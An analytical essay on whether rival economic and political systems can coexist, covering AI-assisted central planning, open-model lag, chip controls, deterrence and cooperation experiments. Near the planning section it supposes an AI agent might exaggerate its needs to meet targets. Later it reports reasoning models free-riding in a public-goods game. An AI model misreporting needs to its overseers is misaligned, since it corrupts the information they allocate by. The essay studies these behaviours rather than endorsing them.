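Counting hours of work would not solve this. Suppose two products each take ten hours to make, including the hour it takes to produce each unit of raw material. The first uses two units of material and eight hours of further work, and the second uses one unit and nine hours. Both count as ten hours, even if the material is scarce and the first product uses twice as much of it.

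Mises conceded that an economy could keep using the methods it had inherited from a market if nothing ever changed. He thought existing state-owned enterprises could keep sensible accounts only because the private firms around them supplied prices and techniques to copy.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in 1936 that a planning board could find the missing prices by trial and error. People would still choose what to buy and where to work. The board would set a price for each material and machine, which managers would have to treat as fixed. It would then raise the price of any good that ran short and lower the price of any good that piled up. According to *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024), the American economist Robert Heilbroner later recalled that people felt Lange had decisively won.

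Three decades later, Lange wrote that his answer would now be "so what's the trouble?", because a computer could solve the board's equations in less than a second. He called the market a computing device from before the electronic age, slow and prone to booms and slumps. But he admitted that some economic problems might be too large for any computer, and he expected socialist countries to keep selling consumer goods through markets.

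Hayek had already objected in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that nobody could write down the right equations in the first place. Much of the knowledge an economy depends on is about particular times and places, such as which machine stands idle or which ship is leaving half empty, and it changes from day to day. Officials who compile statistics have to lump together goods that differ in quality or location, which discards the details that matter for a specific decision.

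Prices let people act on knowledge they don't have. If a tin mine closes, hardly any of the thousands of tin users need to know about it, because the price of tin rises and they use less or switch to substitutes.

### Dividing 100 tonnes of steel

An invented example helps separate the difficulties. A planning board has 100 tonnes of steel to divide between a tractor factory and a shipyard. An extra tonne is worth 120 − x to the tractor factory, where x is the number of tonnes it already has, and 80 − y to the shipyard, which has y. The total value is highest when the last tonne is worth the same in both places. The factory then gets 70 tonnes and the shipyard 30, for a total value of 7,900.

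Lange's board could reach this result without knowing either formula. At a price of 60, the two managers order 60 and 20 tonnes, so 20 tonnes are left over and the board lowers the price. At 40 they order 80 and 40, which is 20 too many. At 50 they order exactly the 100 tonnes available.

The computing problem is to do this for every good at once, when steel mills need coal and coal mines need steel. The Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko joked that computers would need 30,000 years to draw up a complete and balanced plan for a single year, according to Mises Wire's *Will Artificial Intelligence Create a Socialist Paradise?* The BESM-6, a leading Soviet machine of the late 1960s, performed about a million operations a second. The largest supercomputers now perform about a trillion times as many, so 30,000 years of BESM-6 computing would take them about a second. A plan that distinguished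 every size, quality and location of every good would be far bigger, but the amount of arithmetic alone is no longer a strong argument against planning.

Faster computers do not solve the knowledge problem. Suppose a production line at the tractor factory breaks down, so an extra tonne is now worth only 80 − x there. The best division is now 50 tonnes each, which yields a total value of 5,500. A board that relies on last month's figures will send 70 and 30 again and get only 5,100, however fast its computer is.

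There is also an incentive problem, even if the manager knows the truth. If the board rewards the manager for the number of tractors, the manager benefits from exaggerating the steel's value and reporting it as 160 − x. The board believes this and sends 90 tonnes to the factory and 10 to the shipyard, so the total value falls from 7,900 to 7,500. An owner who had to pay for the steel would be more careful, because the exaggerated demand would push the price to 70, while the last 20 tonnes are worth at most 50 each to the factory.

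### Soviet planning and Cybersyn

The Soviet economy worked better than Mises had predicted and worse than Lange had hoped. The Chinese economists Wang and Li (2017) argue in *Big Data, Platform Economy and Market Competition* that it grew rapidly at first because planners could accumulate capital and direct scarce resources to industry. They think it became too rigid in the 1970s and 1980s, when consumers wanted more varied goods and conditions changed faster. By then Soviet industry relied increasingly on foreign machinery and technology.

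This history fits Hayek's argument fairly well. In the 1930s planners knew they wanted steel and power stations and could see how other countries built them. Later they had to choose among far more products and could make less progress by copying. In 1990 Heilbroner, a longtime socialist, wrote that Mises had been right and that Soviet pricing had produced "grotesque misallocations of effort".

But the Soviet Union was also a dictatorship with a very large army, so one can't blame planning for all its failures. Its record also doesn't show how much each problem mattered. Soviet managers had good reason to hide what their factories could do, and better computers would not have made them more honest, because a factory that beat its target was likely to get a higher one the following year.

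Two attempts to computerise planning ended too early to show whether a planned economy could match a market over many years. In the 1960s the mathematician Victor Glushkov proposed a national computer network to help planners allocate resources, but ZNetwork's *How to Make a Pencil* reports that Soviet leaders resisted it. In the early 1970s Salvador Allende's government in Chile worked with the English management theorist Stafford Beer on Cybersyn, a system for gathering information from factories. During a strike by truck owners in 1972, the government used Cybersyn's telex machines to direct the trucks that were still running. This suggests that fast messages can help a government in an emergency, when the goal is simple and shared. Augusto Pinochet's coup in 1973 ended the project before it was fully in place.

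### Planning through state platforms

Wang and Li think that big data makes a new kind of planning possible. They propose that the state own three internet platforms, for data, online shopping and finance, on which companies with all kinds of owners would compete. They compare this to a state-owned airport, where officials assign take-off times but airlines compete for passengers and add or cut flights based on how full their earlier ones were.

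They argue that records of what people browse and buy almost immediately reveal the local knowledge that Hayek thought no central authority could collect. They add that successful platforms tend to become monopolies anyway, and they would prefer the state to be the monopolist.

Most prices would still come from competition between companies, so the proposal largely avoids Mises's objection but would not show that AI can replace markets. It leaves the incentive problem partly unsolved. Wang and Li expect officials to detect misconduct by monitoring the platforms' data, but a state that owns the marketplace and some of the sellers might favour its own companies. They quote Lange's admission that a planning board could keep rational accounts that reflected its bureaucrats' preferences instead of consumers'.

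### When headquarters can own local knowledge

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025), a more formal reply to Hayek, starts from a single business, such as a chain of cafés. A manager who owns a café has a strong reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because the effort pays off even if the manager later falls out with the chain. If this knowledge exists only in the manager's head, headquarters gains nothing by owning the café, since it can't run it well without the manager. Ownership should then stay with the person on the spot, as Hayek concluded.

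AI can turn some of that knowledge into something headquarters can own. A company can train a model on sales records, transcripts and recordings of skilled workers, then copy it to every branch at almost no cost. In Hayek's day a local shopkeeper might have known best which customers liked peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's analysts can now learn this from checkout data.

Once headquarters can own both the café and the knowledge, the better arrangement depends on two quantities. Let λ be the factor by which coordination of all the cafés multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and let α be the fraction of that effort's value that the manager could get without headquarters. If V is the value of a little extra effort when the manager and headquarters work together with just that one café, the part of the manager's reward that depends on ownership is

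V/6 + αV/2 if the manager owns the café

λV/6 if headquarters owns it

The second is larger when λ > 1 + 3α. Central ownership also gives headquarters more reason to invest, so it produces more in total whenever this condition holds. If α is 0.2, the condition holds when coordination makes effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

Headquarters must also be able to process what it knows. If there are N cafés and it can handle only K of them, central ownership is better when

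λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]

With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, λ must exceed about 12 if headquarters can handle ten cafés, but only about 1.2 if it can handle all 100. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to greatly increase this capacity, K, because models can process far more information at once than any executive.

Retail chains have already moved in this direction. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to instruct shops when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%.

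These examples are better evidence that large companies can plan than that a whole economy can be planned. Walmart knows the market price of everything it buys, and its customers can go elsewhere if its plans are bad. A board in charge of the whole economy would have neither market prices nor the loss of customers to guide it. It would be like the state enterprise Mises described, with no private firms around it.

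Even among companies, AI could favor decentralization instead. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, notes that managers at headquarters also have hard-won knowledge, for example about marketing and supply chains. A restaurant owner with good AI could forecast demand as well as a chain does and might no longer need to belong to one. By late 2024, 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI, so access was already wide. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of firms can support conclusions about socialism. If it can, he adds, the same reasoning might predict a new age of small entrepreneurs.

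Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow from the centre to the branches as well as the other way, but think central control will usually prevail where branches depend heavily on one another. They expect some exceptions to last, such as rare situations with little data and decisions that can't wait for a distant computer.

### Whether planners can discover anything new

Economists in the Austrian tradition, who follow Mises and Hayek, reply that the difficulty of computation was never their main objection. Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, argue that better computation can't replace the discoveries people make when they compete. In the steel example, someone might find a way to build tractors with half the steel. Neither of the board's formulas includes that method, and nobody can be sure it works until somebody tries it.

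Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, argues that abolishing the market eliminates entrepreneurs, and that neither AI nor careful planning can recreate them. Karadimas (2023) argues that much local knowledge will remain inaccessible to even the most advanced AI, because people's preferences often do not follow economists' models.

This is partly convincing, because a shopping record shows what people chose from the goods on offer at the prices of the day, but is a much poorer guide to what they would give up for something that doesn't exist yet. However, I see little reason to think that only humans can be entrepreneurs. AI has already found patterns that no person could have worked out by hand, such as in the structure of proteins, and it could presumably propose a better tractor. Dapprich and Greenwood, in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation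 Debate*, also reject the Austrian conclusion and hold that technological advances affect whether planning is feasible.

The harder task is deciding which proposals get the steel. Private investors who keep backing bad projects eventually run out of money. A planning board could fund competing teams of AI agents and close those that failed, but it would have to admit failures, including its own. Lange himself thought bureaucracy was "the real danger of socialism".

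AI agents might ease the incentive problem if they reported honestly and worked hard without a reward. That would remove one of the main advantages of local ownership in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, where owning the café motivates the manager. But an agent trained to meet production targets might learn to exaggerate its needs, much as a human manager does.

Experiments with AI agents could help compare central planning with markets. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite two studies from 2025 in which single agents often did better than teams. These results are weak evidence about plans and markets, because agents that share a task are not competing owners, and the models are more than a year old. In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic let a model make the main decisions for a small shop, and it failed to make a profit. A more useful test would give many agents private information and conflicting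 goals, let some of them lie, and compare a central allocator with a market for the same goods.

### What better planning would change

AI would narrow the gap between planning and markets only if it improved planning more than it improved markets. If it did, market economies would lose one of their historical advantages. Suppose planning lowers a country's growth by 2 percentage points a year. In the earlier two-system model, a market rival's share of the two countries' combined output would rise from 10% to 90% in about 220 years. If AI cut the difference in growth to half a point, this would take about 880 years, and the outcome would probably depend on something else, such as war.

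AI may also make economies harder to plan. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that machines could multiply the situations a plan has to cover. Their formula depends mostly on the ratio of N to K. If AI lets a planner handle 100 businesses instead of ten, but cheap AI agents also increase the number of businesses from 100 to 1,000, λ must still exceed about 12, so the planner is no closer to replacing the market.

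Planning would probably improve first where the state knows what it wants and is the main customer. A government that wants more drones, power stations or data centres needs to know less about consumers' tastes. A centrally planned country could therefore be a serious military rival even while its people had worse goods to buy than people elsewhere.

International competition also limits how far planners can go. Wang and Li reject a fully planned economy partly because they think it would innovate more slowly, and countries that innovate slowly lose in the world market. They write that the market economy is "regrettably" by far the most innovative system, and conclude that socialist countries must keep markets to survive.

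Market economies might themselves move toward central planning. If Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are right, a few American companies could end up planning much of what the country produces, leaving local managers less to decide. The main difference from a Chinese system of state platforms would then be who owned the organizations doing the planning and who received the profits.

Planners might also do better in a world with both kinds of economy than in one without markets. Mises thought that state enterprises depended on prices from the private firms around them, and planned countries can likewise use prices from market economies. The Soviet bloc used world market prices as a guide for trade between its own members. Planning therefore has an advantage when it is rare, because a single planned country can look up what its tin is worth abroad. If every country adopted planning, there would be no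 foreign market prices, and planners would depend entirely on their own calculations.

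## Whether societies behind the frontier can keep up and defend themselves

Different systems are more likely to coexist if the societies that fall behind can copy what the leader knows, and if the leader can't coerce them while they catch up. Rivals can't stop a planned economy from looking up the world price of tin, for example, but they can refuse to sell it chips or keep the best AI models secret.

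### How far the best open models lag

The easiest way to copy an AI model is to download it. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, or weights, that training produced, so anyone with enough computers can run and modify the models. Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models. The best closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service, are American. The time open-weight models take to match closed ones is therefore a rough measure of how far China trails the United States, and of how advanced a model other countries can get without permission from either.

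*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open and closed models using an index that puts models from different years on one scale. An open model's lag is the time since a publicly available closed model first reached its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

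Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found an average lag of four months on its index of general ability in the first part of 2026. The lag is longer in cybersecurity. On Epoch's index of cybersecurity tests, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests on slightly older open models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

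Some of these figures may understate how far behind the followers are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, sometimes without meaning to, so the private tests probably measure the lag more accurately.

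### What a few months amount to

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) converts the lag into the length of the tasks a model can do, measured by how long they take a skilled person. If that length doubles every D months for the best closed models, and the followers are L months behind, the leader's tasks are longer by a factor of

2^(L/D)

Mozilla estimates that the best open models lag the best closed ones by 4.4 months (L), and that the length of task models can complete doubles every 5.5 months (D). Together, these figures imply that the best closed model can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open one can. If the closed model succeeds about half the time on a 12-hour task, the open model has the same success rate on a task of about seven hours.

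The same lag matters more when progress speeds up. The evaluation group METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic said the same month that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its own policy, though it based this on what it expected from future models. If D fell to 2.75 months and the lag stayed at 4.4, the factor would rise to about 3. If the followers also worked twice as fast and cut their lag to 2.2 months, the factor would return to 1.74.

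Whether societies behind the frontier can keep up depends largely on whether copying speeds up along with invention. Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about this, and the public record slightly favours Davidson. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind the frontier at its release in early 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. But Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind in 2024, so the gap has not shrunk steadily.

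All of these comparisons leave out models that the public can't use. The leading American companies have stronger models than the ones they sell, and they can use them for their own research. If a company kept a model to itself for six months, a rival that looked three months behind would be nine months behind. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could also gain by training models directly on user feedback, and predicts that the long-run gap will depend more on economics than on ability. Developers who give their weights away see much less of how people use their models, and earn less to fund the next one.

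### American controls on chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but not consistently. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule. That May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, and it did not replace it until November 2026. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) reports that in the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used. Chinese companies could rent chips in Malaysia or Thailand instead of smuggling them into China.

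The new rule targets this renting. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies companies headquartered in China with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is roughly the computing power of 760 Nvidia H100 chips, and operators can't avoid it by splitting the work between linked sites. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. According to AsiaOne, systems for online shopping and social media are exempt.

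It is too early to know how well the rule will work or how long it will last. Trump said that one camp in his administration wanted to be friendly with China and another wanted "a blowup", and that both views were acceptable.

### Who has the computing power

Epoch AI estimates that the United States has acquired 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and 78% of what was added in the first half of 2026, as the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. Epoch worked largely from customs records, which is possible because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips. China has about 18% of the chips but only about 10% of the computing power, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. All other countries together have less than a fifth of the computing power. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang,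 2026) counts only three Chinese sites among the 60 largest that companies are running or building.

Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If national shares had stayed constant, China would now be about 20 months behind the United States in computing power. Yet its best public model is only three months behind. Chinese developers must be making up most of the difference in other ways, such as using more efficient methods, renting computers abroad, and training on American models' answers.

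China can't make up the difference so easily in using AI. If both countries had the same model and ran it equally efficiently, the United States could run about seven times as many copies. In an economy where AI did most of the work, this would be like having seven times as many workers. The lag between models therefore understates China's disadvantage in the situation Davidson worries about, where output depends on how much machine labour a country can build. These figures leave out China's strengths in factories and electricity.

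### China's controls on its own technology

China now also has technology it wants to protect. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes a draft of 16 October that would control exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AFP's *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (2026) adds that the wider draft, which also covers biotechnology and solar power, would ban 14 exports. These include AI that writes malicious code and models trained on China's "core data", its most sensitive legal category. Public consultation closed on 15 November, and exporters have to register certain transfers until the final rules are issued.

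The exemptions are broad. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The controls would not cover technology that is already public through open release or academic papers, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) applies the draft to particular models. A model would be restricted if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, if it had at least 2 trillion parameters, or if it ranked among the world's top ten. Kimi K3 is over the parameter limit and DeepSeek-V4-Pro is in the top ten, but both are exempt because their weights are public. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also over the parameter limit but would get no exemption because it is closed.

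The draft would give Beijing a way to hold back future Chinese models, since even simplified licensing requires official approval, but people who have already downloaded a model would keep it. Reuters reported in July that officials had talked with companies including Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026) notes that, in the same month, President Xi Jinping was promising to help other countries develop AI and to promote Chinese open-source models.

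Beijing has already blocked the sale of one AI company to a foreign buyer. The founders of Manus, an AI agent company, moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell it to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August.

### How Japan, South Korea and China caught up

Earlier followers took decades to catch up even partway, and they had more help. Japan's income per person rose from about a fifth of the American level in 1950 to about two thirds in 1973, which required it to grow about 5 percentage points a year faster than America's. South Korea's rose from about a tenth of the American level in 1960 to about two thirds today, and China's from about a twentieth in 1978 to a little under a third.

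In each case the leader allowed much of the copying, and often profited from it. Sony licensed the transistor from an American company in the 1950s. South Korea built its first large steelworks with Japanese money and expertise. China let foreign carmakers in on condition that they formed joint ventures with local firms. The United States also bought the followers' exports, and for Japan and South Korea it did so partly because it wanted strong allies in the Cold War. Some followers could grow without first adopting the American system. American occupation authorities drafted Japan's 1947 constitution and imposed economic reforms before its boom. But South Korea grew fastest under military rulers who told banks which companies to lend to, and China kept its party-state.

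Catching up in AI is easier in some ways than catching up in steel or cars, and harder in others. A country can download a model in an afternoon, whereas a steelworks takes years to build and its workers take years to train. But the two leading countries are now trying to limit what they share, and AI could also close the old route out of poverty, which relied on cheap labour. Vietnamese or Ethiopian factories can win orders today because their workers are paid less than workers elsewhere. If robots did the work, low wages would no longer attract orders, and a poor country would have to buy the machines before it had much to sell.

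### Attack and defence

A society that can't keep up may still last if an attacker would lose too much by attacking it. Political scientists use the term "offence-defence balance" for how easy it is to attack compared with defending. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that when defence has the advantage, states can protect themselves without threatening their neighbours, and small ones have a better chance of surviving.

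Suppose an attacker needs k dollars of military power to overcome each dollar of the defender's. The defender is then safe as long as its rival has less than k times its military power. An old military rule of thumb for ground assaults puts k at 3. At that ratio, two states that start equal and spend the same fraction of output on their militaries are safe from each other until one economy is three times as large as the other. That takes 55 years if their growth rates differ by 2 percentage points, but only five and a half years if they differ by 20. The defensive advantage therefore delays the danger from a fast-growing rival but doesn't remove it.

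AI could shift the balance between attack and defense in either direction. In Ukraine, cheap drones have made it hard for either army to advance without heavy losses, which has helped Ukraine, the smaller country. Swarms of autonomous drones might instead overwhelm a defender who had fewer of them, and the richer side could build more.

When software developers publish a security fix, they also reveal the flaw, and attackers can exploit it until users install the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October report in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks on six releases before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Weak states and criminals can download the same model, so this doesn't only favour the powerful. But a country that relies on open models for its defence is six or seven months behind an attacker with the best closed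 models, and may miss flaws that the attacker can find. It could shorten that gap by buying protection from an American company, if the US government allowed it.

### Nuclear weapons and economic decline

Nuclear deterrence depends much less on relative wealth. A state only needs to be able to do unacceptable damage after being attacked, which it can do without matching its rival's forces. South Korea's economy is more than fifty times as large as North Korea's, and it is allied with the United States, yet neither ally has tried to conquer the North since it acquired nuclear weapons. A nuclear state whose share of world output fell from 20% to 1% could in principle remain just as dangerous to invade.

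If n warheads survive a first strike and each has a probability q of getting through the attacker's defences, the probability that at least one arrives is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Surviving warheads | Defences stop 95% | Defences stop 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 1% |

The attacker's wealth matters only if it can reduce n or q, and AI might help with both. It could combine satellite images, radio signals and undersea sensor data to find mobile launchers and submarines, and automated factories could build enormous numbers of interceptors. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that better sensors and more accurate weapons were already making nuclear forces easier to destroy.

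The defender can respond with decoys, more launchers or quieter submarines, and the attacker has to be almost perfect. If the attacker found 90 of a hundred warheads and had a 95% chance of stopping each of the other ten, it would still face a 40% chance of losing a city. No government could properly test such a system before risking its population on it. So I expect deterrence to outlast a modest lead in AI. But the calculation assumes that warheads fail independently, and a cyberattack on the command system might disable them all at once. This seems the most worrying possibility, because the defender might not know about the weakness until it was too late.

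Even a mistaken belief that deterrence was failing could be dangerous. A government that expected to lose its missiles might keep them ready to launch at very short notice, or let a machine decide whether to launch them. According to AsiaOne, the United States and China have agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear-weapons decisions.

Nuclear weapons also protect a society from only some kinds of pressure. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads when its system collapsed. A threat of nuclear war over an embargo or the loss of a few thousand engineers isn't believable, so a nuclear state can still lose its industries, its most productive people or its access to chips. It may decide to copy its rival because of those losses.

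### Countries that are neither American nor Chinese

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and most of the others have neither a leading AI company nor many chips. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, objects that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed.

Joining an alliance is the quickest way for a country behind the frontier to get near it. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies should cooperate on AI infrastructure and that they have a narrow window in which to pull ahead. An ally can expect better access to chips and models, and perhaps military protection. In return, it may have to follow the leader's export controls and put up with pressure on its own laws. *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition* (McBride, 2025) describes the European Union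 as entirely dependent on the United States for most of its technology, and notes that the American administration has attacked its regulatory approach. Europe can keep different rules within the alliance only as far as the United States tolerates them.

Some allies have more to bargain with. The Netherlands has ASML, South Korea makes much of the memory that AI chips need, and Taiwan makes and packages the chips. A small country that controls an essential step can ask for a lot in return, but this also gives larger countries a reason to want control of that step.

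Open models offer more independence because nobody can take back weights that a country has already downloaded, and the country can adapt them to its own language and laws. McBride points to India, which has no leading model of its own but has many engineers who work with open ones. India has also built public digital systems, such as payments and identity, that other developing countries have adopted. In one of McBride's scenarios, the United States keeps its best AI to itself, and Europe and India, possibly with China, offer the world an open alternative for running governments. This alternative would be somewhat less capable, but most tax offices don't need the most capable model.

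The plan's weakness is its dependence on others to keep releasing new models. If the releases stopped and the length of tasks that closed frontier models can complete kept doubling every five and a half months, a country still using its old weights would fall behind by a further factor of about 20 in two years. It would also have trouble building a replacement, since none of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined included the full recipe for the training data.

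A country can reduce this dependence by training its own models. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. A broadcaster in New Zealand has built speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that provided them. These projects don't come close to the frontier, but they preserve skills and local control, which a society with unusual rules might value more than high benchmark scores.

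A country needs hardware even to run models developed elsewhere. One copy of a model with 2 trillion parameters needs at least 25 H100 chips to hold it in memory, if each parameter takes up one byte. Almost any government could afford that for its ministries, but automating a whole economy would take far more chips, and most would be American designs. Under the November rule, Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil need American licences to import the most advanced ones. AsiaOne reports that American companies with data centres in those countries are exempt, so a Malaysian company may have to wait for American permission to buy chips that an American company in Malaysia can install without a licence.

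## What movement between systems rewards

A society may have warheads to deter attack and downloaded AI models to keep it close to the technological frontier, yet still lose the people and companies that pay for its way of life. How much this threatens its system depends on who leaves, who arrives and what they can take with them.

### Theories of leaving

In 1956 the American economist Charles Tiebout gave an optimistic account of movement between towns. People who are willing to pay high taxes for good schools settle in one town, and people who prefer low taxes and fewer services settle in another. Each town can then provide roughly what its residents want, and the towns stay different. Tiebout assumed that people could choose from many towns, knew what each one offered and could move freely. He also assumed that everyone lived on dividends, so that nobody had to live near a job. This last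 assumption was unrealistic in 1956, but it might describe an automated economy in which people own shares.

Albert Hirschman was less sure that leaving improves anything. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he observed that members of a declining organisation can either leave or stay and complain. Departures may alarm the people in charge, but they also remove the critics. Nigeria's state railway stayed bad despite competition from lorries, because the customers who might have fought for better service switched to lorries and the government covered the railway's losses.

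The German economist Hans-Werner Sinn argued in *The New Systems Competition* (2003) that states took on tasks that markets had failed to perform, so competition between states brings the market failure back. No company can insure people against low earning power, because by the time they are old enough to buy a policy, many already know how they will fare. A state can provide this insurance by taxing high earners and supporting low earners. But if people can move freely, a generous state attracts those who need support and loses those who pay for it.

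Tiebout and Sinn can both be right about different things. A town can charge its residents for a park they enjoy without driving them away, but if it taxes the rich to support the poor, the rich may leave. Free movement should therefore let places keep differences that reflect their residents' tastes, while gradually reducing differences in how much they redistribute.

### A free choice between two sets of rules

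In 2006, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach published an experiment in which 84 participants played 30 rounds in seven populations of 12. At the start of each round, participants chose which of two groups to join. Members could punish and reward each other in only one of the groups.

Everyone then received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into their group's common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members, whatever each had contributed. If all 12 people joined the same group and contributed everything, each got back 32 tokens. But if one of them contributed nothing, that person kept 20 tokens and received 2.67 fewer from the pot, ending up 17.33 tokens ahead.

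Next, everyone received another 20 tokens. In the group with sanctions, a member could spend one token to give another member one or take three away. If six members each spent a token to punish a free rider, the free rider would lose 18 tokens, slightly more than they had gained. Each of the six would have earned more by leaving the punishment to the others, so a group of purely selfish members would punish nobody.

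| | Group with sanctions | Group without sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people, first round | 36.9% | 63.1% |
| Average contribution, first round | 12.96 | 7.17 |
| Average earnings, first round | 39.20 | 44.30 |
| Share of people, last round | 92.9% | 7.1% |
| Average contribution, last round | 19.29 | 3.21 |
| Average earnings, last round | 51.39 | 41.93 |

At first, most people chose the group without sanctions, and those who chose the group with sanctions earned less. But about a fifth of the high contributors punished low contributors, who then tended to give more. After the fifth round, average earnings were higher with sanctions than without. Gürerk and colleagues wrote that the group without sanctions became "fully depopulated", a slight exaggeration, since six of the 84 people were still in it at the end.

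The better system would have lost if people had made one permanent choice at the start. People in real societies seldom get 30 easy attempts. Someone who emigrates has to leave friends behind and perhaps learn a language, and may not be able to return.

The result has held up fairly well. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. In five cities, the results met all the criteria the team had set in advance: most people finished in the group with sanctions, and its members contributed and earned more than the others. In Oxford and Warsaw, its members did not earn significantly more. The share of participants in that group in the last round ranged from 64% in Oxford to 97% in Zurich. The initial dislike of sanctions was less robust, as more than half of the participants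 in every city chose them in the first round.

All seven cities are in Europe, and Lo Iacono and colleagues warn against assuming that people elsewhere would behave the same way. In 2008, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran a game in 16 cities around the world that allowed punishment but gave players no choice of group. In some cities, including Athens and Muscat, people often punished high contributors too, and punishment did much less to increase cooperation. A group's power to punish doesn't attract people if members use it against high contributors.

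The experiment also had no ruler. Members punished each other as equals, and any of them could leave in the next round. It therefore supports the view that people will move towards enforceable rules, but provides little evidence about whether they would choose a government to enforce them.

### The same choice given to language models

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave nearly the same game to language models. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, with the same endowments and costs of punishment and reward. Each copy saw what the others had done but could not talk to them. The prompts described the rules but did not give the models a goal.

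| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Choices of the group with sanctions | Contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% |
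| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

The last five rows show OpenAI models trained to reason at length before answering, and all five contributed less than the four conventional models. The o1-mini copies often explained that contributing nothing would maximise their own payoff. The o3-mini copies on high reasoning earned about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished, presumably because their punishments destroyed more tokens than their cooperation created. The results for o3-mini on high reasoning and for o1-preview each come from a single run.

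The conventional models reached a similar result to the human players but relied more on rewards. People in the 2006 experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o never punished. A group that relies on rewards may do well while everyone cooperates, but it has little to deter newcomers who don't cooperate.

These are early 2025 models, and later work suggests that reasoning does not explain why some models are selfish and others cooperate. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on four games in which selfish play harms the group. They told each model to maximise its own points. When a game was played only once, the newer models nearly always played selfishly, whether or not they reasoned at length. The older GPT-4o was the exception, cooperating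 about half the time in most of the games.

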